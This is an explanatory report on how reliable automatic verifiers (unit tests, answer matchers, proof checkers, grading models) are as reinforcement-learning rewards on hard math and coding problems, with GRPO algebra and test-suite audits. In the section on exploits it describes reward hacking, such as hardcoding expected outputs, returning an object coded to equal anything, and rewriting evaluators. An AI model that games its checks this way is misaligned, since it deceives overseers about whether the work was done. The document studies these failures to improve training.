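# How Reliable Automatic Rewards Are on Harder Math and Coding Problems

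## How tests, answer keys and proof checkers become rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose solutions a program can check. The model writes many responses to a problem, the program, called the verifier, accepts some and rejects the rest, and the training algorithm makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. For coding problems, the verifier is usually a suite of tests. For mathematics, it may be a comparison with a stored answer, a formal proof checker, or a second language model that grades written proofs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with its R1 model in January 2025.

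An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, commonly takes its rewards from a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model finds wrong responses that score well, so reward rises without any improvement at the task. Fixed rules looked safer, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes using them for checkable math and code, calls them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 report, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), rejects neural reward models because they "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. A few months later, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, also said that simple accuracy rewards leave little room for hacking, but conceded that rules can fail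 in corner cases. Much of the later research bears on whether hard problems have more of those corner cases.

### One problem through a training step

Suppose the problem is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the verifier tests the function on three lists. The model writes a group of solutions to the problem. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each group has 16 solutions and each training step covers 32 problems, for a total of 512 responses. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. DeepSeek also added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses, which is too many for people to grade.

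The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then scores each response against the others in its group. Write *m* for the mean of the group's rewards and *s* for their standard deviation. A response with reward *r* then has the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 functions, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each accepted function gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one, that function gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26. When a share *m* of the group passes, each accepted response gets √((1−*m*)/*m*), so its advantage is larger when fewer responses pass. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of GRPO's biases that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on problems where nearly all or nearly none of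 the responses pass. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division.

Finally, the algorithm updates the model's parameters to make every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It clips the change so that no single step moves the model too far, and many labs add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. The next step starts with new samples from the updated model.

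When all 16 responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step. This usually happens with problems far beyond the model's ability. But if all 16 functions are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that function gets the full advantage of +3.87. The update then pushes the model toward it exactly as it would toward a correct one, because the formula uses only the rewards.

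### What each verifier compares

A test suite compares a program's outputs with expected outputs on inputs chosen in advance, so behavior that no test exercises has no effect on the reward. The reward is usually all or nothing. In *KAT-V1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, a program gets the full reward if it passes every test and zero if it fails any. Some training pipelines instead base the reward on the fraction of tests passed. The suites can be very small. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counted an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a public collection of short Python exercises that researchers also use for training. An extended version has about 105 per task.

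An answer matcher compares a model's final answer with a reference answer stored with the problem. The model has to put its answer in a marked place, typically a box. The matcher extracts the answer, standardizes the notation and checks whether the two are equal. A matcher that only compared strings would reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", even though they are the same number. The matcher ignores the reasoning, so a model that makes algebra mistakes but still reaches the right number gets the full reward.

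A formal proof checker examines every step of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the process for Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. The model receives a formal statement and writes a sequence of tactics, which are commands that break the goal into smaller goals. Lean runs the tactics and records where any of them fails. Its kernel, a small core program, then checks whether the finished proof establishes the formal statement. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and it goes into the same GRPO formula. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem that a mathematician had in mind, so if somebody translated the problem badly, a valid proof may prove the wrong thing.

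Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and checking those proofs automatically requires a grading model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. It compares the proof with a written rubric and needs no reference solution. Experts scored sample proofs to provide the training data, and the grader received a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs. Shao and colleagues noticed that a grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults existed. Because the reward once again comes from a neural network, the early 2025 safety argument for rules-only rewards no longer applies.

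### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The table shows invented counts for 100 responses.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong responses | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on probing verifiers for flaws before training, uses the same ratio. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 36 of 48, or 75%. The false positive rate is easy to mistake for the share of rewards that go to wrong responses, which is 25% in this example.

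The Youden index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.7. In training, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, and J is the difference. When J is zero, the two averages are equal and the verifier provides no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong responses receive the higher average reward. If the two error rates stay fixed, J doesn't depend on the share of responses that are correct, whereas precision does.

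All of this assumes that someone knows which responses are correct. In practice, researchers substitute a stricter check, such as held-out tests that the model never sees, but this check also makes errors. When Zhang inspected the MBPP programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones, only about half were verifiably wrong. Researchers also define "correct" differently. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team counts a right answer reached by wrong reasoning as a false positive. If the task is only to produce the answer, the verifier was right to accept that response. Error rates from studies that use different definitions are not comparable.

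### Four meanings of "harder"

Whether verifiers get worse on harder problems depends on what makes a problem hard, and studies use at least four notions.

Difficulty is often a human judgment, such as a school grade, an expert's rating, the level of a contest, or the share of contestants who failed. *Kimi k1.5* uses labels of this kind to start training on easy problems and move up. It also measures difficulty by solve rate, the probability that one sampled response is correct. The Kimi Team had a model answer each question ten times and treated a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty. This fits the measure to the model being trained, but a pass rate counts acceptances, so a lenient verifier makes a problem look easier than it is (in the table above, the solve rate is 40% and the pass rate 48%). The measure also goes out of date as the model improves. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs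 Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tried to predict difficulty from a small math model's internal activations during GRPO training. Their predictions of human-based difficulty became more accurate as training went on, while their predictions of difficulty based on other models' success rates became less accurate. However, the human-based labels came from contest problems and the model-based labels from grade-school word problems, so the source of the label may not fully explain the difference.

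A problem can also be harder because it is longer or more complex. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a set of games for studying reward hacking, raises difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Checking a finished Tower of Hanoi is about as easy with many disks as with few, so this kind of experiment shows how a model reacts to difficulty but provides little evidence about whether the check becomes less reliable. A large software task, by contrast, has more behavior for the tests to miss.

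Finally, a problem may be too hard for a human checker to judge. Shao and colleagues began to meet this difficulty when labeling proofs by hand, which took longer as the problems grew harder and the errors subtler. Hopes for RLVR are also highest for problems beyond human judgment. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the prospect of solving any task that a verifier can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans". Evidence of reliability is scarcest for these problems, because measuring a verifier's errors requires somebody to know the truth.

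These notions overlap much less than one might expect. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty. It applied the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). The highest correlation between these estimates and a human-based measure was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 on grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on MATH. An earlier study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), also found fairly low correlations between hardness measures and recommended using several. So a finding that tests leak more on problems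 people rate as hard does not establish that they leak more on problems with a low solve rate, and neither finding is much evidence about problems nobody can check.

*Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on another reasoning model, rates difficulty by published labels where they exist, by pass rates where it has reference solutions, and by a language model's estimate otherwise. It also drops math problems whose answers its rule-based checker cannot reliably verify. The Kimi Team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, along with any question whose answer a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, because it had found that some complex problems have easily guessable answers. The hard problems left after such filtering are the ones that are easy to check, so error rates measured on them probably make the verifier look more reliable than it is.

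### Honest mistakes and exploits

In the earlier second-largest-number problem, one response sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element. This works on [1, 4, 9] but fails on [5, 5, 3], where it returns 5 instead of 3. If none of the three tests repeats the largest number, the verifier accepts the response. A wrong response that was written as an honest attempt and passes a weak verifier is called a natural false positive. Another response stores the three expected outputs and looks them up. A third returns an object coded to equal anything, so every comparison succeeds. The last two responses are exploits, which use a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task.

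Terms vary between papers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call every accepted wrong response a hack, which is reasonable for their purpose because expected reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts. But the difference between exploits and natural false positives matters a good deal for detection. Zhang notes that the exploits researchers usually study leave traces in the code, such as a rewritten evaluator or a hardcoded test case, while natural false positives leave none. A monitor that scans for suspicious code will therefore always pass the sorting function. Some cases fall in between. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark where models had to infer a general rule from examples but instead listed each example's label, which was all that the checker tested. The models had not done the task, although they had not tampered with anything.

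Natural false positives also differ from random noise. Occasional random errors in a verifier's verdicts would tend to average out over many samples, but a weak test suite rewards the same wrong program every time it appears.

Both kinds of error could increase with difficulty, but for different reasons. If tests cover less of what a hard task requires, natural false positives should become more common even if the model behaves the same way. Exploits should also increase if honest attempts no longer receive any reward, even when the verifier is no weaker than before. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a related disagreement among researchers over whether a trained model inherits its hacking from the base model or training amplifies it. Zhang's results lean toward inheritance, because untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, but they come from short Python exercises and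 models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

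## Theory: why the same verifier is less trustworthy when correct answers are rare

A verifier can make errors at exactly the same rates on easy and hard problems and still give a far larger share of its rewards to wrong responses on the hard ones. Let *s* be the solve rate. A sampled response is both correct and accepted with probability *s*·TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1−*s*)·FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the correct part of everything accepted:

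$$\text{precision} = \frac{s \cdot \text{TPR}}{s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Take a verifier that accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, and sample 10,000 responses to problems at three levels of difficulty.

| Solve rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

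Every row uses the same verifier, but at lower solve rates more of the responses are wrong, and each wrong response has a chance of being accepted. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 19 here. Starting odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 19 to 1, or 95% precision, while starting odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or about 16%. To reach 95% precision at a solve rate of 1%, the verifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, a hundred times lower than its current 5%.

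Averages over a training set can hide this. If the model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, overall precision is 87%, because most of the accepted responses come from the easier half. In this calculation, "hard" means only that the model rarely solves the problem. If experts rate a problem as difficult but the model solves it nine times in ten, precision on it is above 99%.

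### Do the error rates stay fixed?

The table holds the two error rates constant, but some evidence suggests that verifiers reject correct answers more often on harder problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models grade one another's answers to math, knowledge and reasoning questions without seeing the reference answers. They split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured as the average pass rate of all 15 models. As problems got harder, the graders recognized correct answers less often, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi found that one grader of this kind rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

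Precision falls when the verifier rejects about half of the correct responses, but most of the loss in precision comes from correct responses being rare. At a solve rate of 1%, reducing the true positive rate from 95% to 51% lowers precision from 16% to about 9%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that language models used as graders miss more errors when a stronger model makes them. A better model therefore raises the solve rate, which raises precision, but may also raise the false positive rate, which lowers it. Going from a solve rate of 1% to 5% multiplies the odds of a correct response by about five, so the false positive rate would have to grow more than fivefold before precision fell. For test suites, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect coverage to deteriorate as coding problems get harder, until passing the tests is almost unrelated to correctness. They give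 this as a reason for their study and do not measure it.

### The weight GRPO puts on a rare acceptance

GRPO makes low precision matter more because it gives accepted responses more weight when fewer of them are accepted. If only one of 16 responses is accepted, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each accepted response when half the group passes.

On a problem with a solve rate of 1%, the verifier from the table accepts 5.9% of responses. It accepts no responses in about 38% of groups and exactly one in another 38%. That one response is wrong 84% of the time, so the most common informative update on this problem puts almost four times the usual weight on a response that is probably wrong.

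A lone accepted response gets more weight, but the group's total positive advantage is smaller, at 3.9 with one acceptance and 8 with eight. Much of the extra weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops this division, gives a lone accepted response an advantage of 0.94, against 0.5 for each accepted response when half the group passes, so the ratio between the two cases falls from 3.9 to 1.9.

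Another common modification, used in a variant called DAPO, works in the opposite direction. It discards groups in which every response received the same reward. If the model cannot solve a problem at all and the false positive rate is still 5%, DAPO discards 44% of the groups. The other 56% remain only because the verifier accepted at least one wrong response, so they all train the model toward wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

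### Why random errors mostly slow learning down

It would be natural to conclude that training on a problem with 16% precision must make the model worse. Rad and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. Suppose errors are random given correctness, meaning that every wrong response has the same 5% chance of acceptance each time, whatever it contains. Write *J* for the Youden index, TPR − FPR. The average reward on the problem is then FPR + *J*·*s*. Subtracting it from the average reward of each kind of response gives

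$$\text{correct: } J(1-s), \qquad \text{wrong: } -J s$$

With a perfect verifier, *J* is 1, and the expected reward is 1−*s* above the average for a correct response and *s* below it for a wrong one. Random errors multiply both differences by *J* without changing their signs. At a solve rate of 1%, correct responses are 0.891 above the average and wrong ones 0.009 below it. The 495 mistaken acceptances are spread over 9,900 wrong responses, so the verifier rejects any given kind of wrong response 19 times, on average, for each time it accepts one. An individual accepted response is probably wrong, but no particular kind of wrong response earns more than the average reward in expectation.

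Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for training. They treat the model as choosing among recurring ways of answering a problem and follow the average GRPO update in continuous time. Written for the solve rate, their equation for the two-way case is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, s^2 (1-s)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. Above zero, accuracy climbs toward 100%. At zero it stays where it is, and below zero it collapses. The authors summarize the case above zero as "rate, not fate": noise changes how long learning takes but not where it ends. By their estimate, a verifier with *J* = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. They also injected random errors into training on Python problems and saw the turning point at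 zero.

The verifier in the table has a *J* of 0.9 in all three rows, so if its errors are random, hard problems alone can never reverse the direction of learning.

Verifier errors can slow learning considerably, though. Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by *J* is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. This factor depends on problem difficulty. At a solve rate of 50%, the equation gives learning at 90% of the speed with a perfect verifier. At 1%, the speed falls to 38% because false positives greatly increase σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Even with perfect rewards, learning at 1% is more than a hundred times slower than at 50%, because the model so rarely samples a correct answer.

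The equation also describes an average, and real groups are small enough that results fluctuate around it. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift and find that they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size. On a hard problem the average push is tiny, so drift may matter more than it does on an easy one. If the model never produces a correct response, training has nothing to amplify, however good the verifier is. Gupta and Joshi point out that noisy training reaches the same endpoint as noise-free training only when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty, the endpoint depends on *J*, so more steps may not close the gap.

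### When the same wrong response passes every time

The argument so far assumes that errors are random, but a test suite's errors are not. A false positive rate of 5% could mean that every wrong program has a 5% chance of passing, or that one wrong program in twenty always passes and the rest never do. The error rates and *J* are the same in both cases.

Rerunning a fixed test suite doesn't improve precision, because an incorrect response that passes once will pass every time. If the verifier's errors were instead random and independent, running it three times and rewarding only responses that pass every time would lower the true positive rate to 86% and the false positive rate to about 0.01%. At a solve rate of 1%, this would raise precision from 16% to almost 99%.

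Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic when it depends on a property of the response, and exploitable when the model produces responses with that property often enough for training to reinforce it. *J* is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors are systematic or exploitable. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) injected systematic errors into training on a simple task and found the outcomes hard to predict from *J* or the overall error rate.

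A small example makes the mechanism visible. Suppose the model chooses among a few types of response, and a softmax turns a score θ for each type, called a logit, into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the verifier accepts type *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *J*_R be total acceptance, the sum of *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ over all types. (Total acceptance is the expected reward and has nothing to do with the Youden index.) Differentiating it with respect to a logit gives

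$$\frac{\partial J_R}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i (R_i - J_R)$$

For an accepted type, the gradient is *p*ᵢ(1−*J*_R). The factor 1−*J*_R is the same for every accepted type, so the gradient is proportional to how common the type already is. Moya and colleagues use this setup to show that an accepted wrong type becomes more common relative to the correct type whenever it is already the more common one.

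Now put a wrong response that always passes, with a probability of 5%, into an easy problem and a hard one.

| Type of response | Easy: probability | Easy: logit gradient | Hard: probability | Hard: logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | +0.210 | 1% | +0.009 |
| Wrong, always accepted | 5% | +0.018 | 5% | +0.047 |
| Wrong, always rejected | 35% | −0.228 | 94% | −0.056 |

On the easy problem, the correct type's logit rises twelve times as fast as the accepted wrong type's. The wrong type loses share among accepted responses and becomes rarer overall, even though the verifier rewards it every time. On the hard problem, the wrong type's logit rises five times as fast as the correct type's. Both types gain probability from the rejected responses, so accuracy improves slightly at first, but the wrong type starts with 83% of accepted responses and its share grows.

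The Youden index, which is higher for better verifiers, does not reveal this. It is 0.88 on the easy problem and 0.95 on the hard one, where training goes wrong, because the same 5% is a smaller fraction of a larger pool of wrong responses.

Following the gradient to the end gives nearly all of the probability to whichever accepted type started out more common. (The difference between e^−θ for the correct type and e^−θ for the accepted wrong type stays constant, so when one logit grows without limit, the other cannot.) Rad and colleagues derive a similar "winner-take-all" result for GRPO, in which the correct approach with the highest initial probability displaces the other correct approaches. Their formula depends only on rewards, so the result also applies to a wrong approach that the verifier always accepts. On a hard problem, such an approach is more likely to have the highest initial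 probability.

Moya and colleagues warn that this effect comes from the softmax parameterization and that neural networks may not all show it. The result also depends on what counts as a type. If the 60% of correct responses on the easy problem were split evenly among twenty unrelated approaches, each would have 3%, and the wrong response at 5% would become the most common accepted type.

A different update rule gives a milder outcome. According to Rad and colleagues, GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the current model makes all accepted types grow by the same proportion, so the ratio between the correct type and the accepted wrong type never changes. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about the best possible policy when training penalizes distance from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, that policy becomes the starting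 model restricted to the responses that the verifier accepts. Its accuracy is therefore the precision at the start of training, which is 92% on the easy problem and 17% on the hard one. Whether training amplifies the wrong response or preserves its share depends on the algorithm, but the reward does not push training to remove it in either case.

For networks whose parameters affect many responses at once, Moya and colleagues derive a general condition, assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Write *q* for the wrong share of accepted responses, which is one minus precision. Let *g*_C, *g*_W and *g*_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, accepted wrong and rejected responses. The wrong share grows when

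$$(g_W - g_C) \cdot (g_C - g_N) + q \, \lVert g_W - g_C \rVert^2 > 0$$

The term with *q* is never negative and represents the pull of the wrong responses that already receive rewards. The other term describes spillover, which is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favors the accepted wrong ones. Spillover can also be negative enough to cancel the pull. Because *q* appears in the condition, the precision calculation does matter for training. On a hard problem *q* starts out high, so the spillover has to be more strongly negative to keep the wrong share from growing.

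Moya and colleagues checked this in a simple simulated choice problem. When wrong responses made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness both rose. With 30%, correctness rose for a while and then declined. With 50%, it fell throughout the recorded period. They also prove that it can be impossible to tell which of these is happening, even from a complete record of training. Their theory covers exact gradient ascent on expected reward, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO itself as the field's largest gap.

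### Broken tasks pile up among the unsolved

Another reason to distrust rewards on hard problems applies even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Suppose that 5 of 100 tasks are broken, meaning that no correct solution can pass their checks, perhaps because a reference answer is wrong or a test checks for behavior that the task never mentions. Suppose also that models solve 95% of the other 95 tasks. The unsolved tasks are then the 5 broken ones and an average of 4.75 sound ones, so about 51% of the unsolved tasks are broken.

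The share of unsolved tasks that are broken depends heavily on how good the models are. When models solve half of the sound tasks, fewer than 10% of the unsolved tasks are broken, but when they solve 99%, 84% are. As models improve, the checks at the hard end of a benchmark or training set can therefore appear to get worse even though the tests haven't changed.

On these tasks the true positive rate is zero. If the verifier accepts any answer, its precision is zero and its Youden index is negative, and Rad and colleagues predict collapse when the index is negative. A lab that drops solved problems and keeps training on the rest will unintentionally increase the share of these tasks in its training data, and its model will be able to earn a reward on them only by giving wrong answers.

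This is a selection effect, so it doesn't show that correct checks are harder to write for hard tasks. Overly strict checks lower a task's pass rate and overly lenient ones raise it, so sorting by pass rate moves tasks with strict checks toward the hard end and tasks with lenient checks toward the easy end. Some of the worst checks for false positives may therefore be on tasks labeled easy. A broken task can also leave the unsolved group and count as a success once models find an exploit that passes it.

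### Sampling until something passes

Many systems also use verifiers after training, sampling responses until one passes and submitting it. This is a useful test of the precision calculation because the model is no longer learning. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observe that drawing more samples does not lower the chance that an accepted response is wrong. False positives therefore limit accuracy, however many samples a system draws.

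Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the case in which a system draws *N* samples and submits a random accepted one. If *a* is the probability that the verifier accepts a single sample, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

$$\text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-a)^N\right)$$

For the problem with a solve rate of 1%, where *a* is 5.9% and precision is 16%, the system succeeds 7.3% of the time with 10 samples, not far below the 9.6% that a perfect verifier would achieve. With 100 samples, it succeeds 16% of the time, against 63% for a perfect verifier, and further samples add almost nothing. Iyengar notes that small budgets make the verifier look nearly perfect. The system also stops after 17 samples on average, instead of the 100 it would need with a perfect verifier, because it usually accepts a wrong answer first.

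Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on accuracy using MBPP and HumanEval, a similar collection of short Python problems. They sampled at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models of different strengths. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some of these models, accuracy with unlimited attempts remained below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the result partly reflects the quality of those tests.

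Iyengar found that wrong solutions passed the tests more often when they came from stronger models on HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests, a set of contest problems. This appears to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues' results, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues plot precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, while Iyengar reports the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that are accepted. A stronger model's wrong solutions can be more likely to pass, yet its precision can still be higher because it produces far fewer of them.

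Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for submitting a wrong program, since hidden bugs can do more harm than having no program at all. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. They also found that the false positive rate rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt is independent of the last, so the rise is again due to selection. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

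A verifier that produces a score leaves one more option, which is to raise the passing mark. Dorner and colleagues analyze this with the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the passing mark changes. With an ever stricter mark and an unlimited budget, accuracy on a problem approaches

$$\frac{k s}{k s + (1 - s)}$$

where *k* is the slope of the curve at its strict end, where the false positive rate nears zero. This is the precision formula again, with *k* in place of TPR/FPR. Reaching 95% requires a slope of 19 at a solve rate of 50% and almost 1,900 at 1%. The limit disappears only if some correct responses score higher than every wrong one. Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* samples leads to the same limit.

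Asking several graders, or the same one several times, may not help either. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote reinforces the verdict most judges give, even when it is wrong. It lowers the ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

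A developer also cannot find the ceiling by extrapolating from a few samples, because performance with few samples depends on how the verifier behaves with a low passing mark, while performance with many depends on how it behaves with a very high one. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results are compatible with later accuracy of zero or 100%. If the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy cannot fall, but it may still stop improving immediately or rise to 100%. In their experiments on grade-school math, verifiers that performed almost identically when choosing among up to three answers differed clearly when choosing among more.

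## Audits of unit tests, from contest problems to software repositories

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a contest problem to explain how an unacceptable program can pass a great many tests. The problem gives a tree of *n* nodes with a weight on every edge and asks for the sum of the distances from all the nodes to the root. The obvious program walks from each node up to the root, adding the weights along the way. It always prints the right answer, but contests also limit running time, usually to a few seconds, and this program's running time depends on the shape of the tree.

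Take *n* = 100,000, and suppose a test generator builds random trees by attaching each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one. The average node is then about 11 steps from the root, so the program takes about 1.1 million steps in total. If the tree is a single chain, the nodes are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99,999 steps from the root, and the total is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = 4{,}999{,}950{,}000$$

The program takes about 4,500 times as many steps on the chain as on the random tree. At 100 million steps per second, it finishes the random tree in a hundredth of a second and the chain in 50 seconds. A good program gets each node's distance by adding one edge to its parent's distance, which takes 99,999 additions on either tree.

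More random trees wouldn't help catch the slow program. The generator produces a chain only if every new node attaches to the one before it, which has a 1 in 362,880 chance of happening with ten nodes. Small chains don't help either, since the program needs only 45 steps for a chain of ten nodes. To push it past a two-second limit, a test needs a large tree whose nodes are on average at least 2,000 edges from the root, and people are unlikely to build one unless they have the slow program in mind.

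He and colleagues also found real cases. One problem on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, gives a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights and asks for the longest walk to the right that never climbs. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote a program that starts a new walk from every square. With random heights, most walks end almost immediately and the program makes about 170,000 comparisons, but with steadily falling heights it makes about 5 billion. The program passed the randomly generated tests and failed the official ones.

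### Hand-checking accepted programs

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reported the first large audit of this problem in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They took 50 problems from each of several collections, all apparently solved by one of their models, and read one accepted program per problem. They call the share of these programs that were wrong the false positive rate, but in this report's terms it is one minus precision.

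| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The fall from 62% to 4% came from two changes. Li and colleagues generated new tests by mutating existing ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters, and kept a test only if 30 correct programs gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 14%.

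The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied most of the problems, doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, and writing out a tree of 100,000 nodes takes around a million characters. The public data therefore lacks the long tests that catch slow programs, and small changes to short tests don't replace them.

Li and colleagues remark that the problems in APPS and HumanEval are less complex, and that this tends to lower the false positive rate (the share of accepted programs that are wrong). They didn't test this by comparing easy and hard problems within one collection. Comparing collections can't isolate the effect of difficulty either, because they drew up to a million samples per problem for CodeContests and only 200 for HumanEval, and heavier sampling also raises the false positive rate. The audit showed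 that common test suites accepted many wrong programs in 2022, but it didn't measure how the false positive rate changes with difficulty.

### Precision at each level of difficulty

He and colleagues did measure one. They built HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems with new tests, by having GPT-4o write programs that generate test inputs. Some of these programs produce random inputs of realistic size. For others, the prompt first asks for several flawed solutions to the problem and then for inputs that would make them fail, which might put a chain into the tests for the tree problem. The expected outputs come from up to eight programs written by people, which must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

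To audit the tests, HardTests judged which programs were correct by using official tests that AtCoder had once published and by submitting programs to Codeforces. It compared its own tests with older collections, including TACO, whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The table shows precision and then the true positive rate, both in percent, for programs by a small model, a stronger model and human contestants. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese programming site, and run from beginner problems to national olympiads, with the top four of the seven levels merged.

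| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96 / 80 | 76 / 81 | 54 / 65 | 18 / 90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95 / 98 | 95 / 98 | 71 / 75 | 56 / 95 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 100 / 76 | 97 / 76 | 91 / 75 | 63 / 75 |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 93 | 82 / 96 |
| People | TACO | 96 / 89 | 91 / 82 | 76 / 79 | 62 / 74 |
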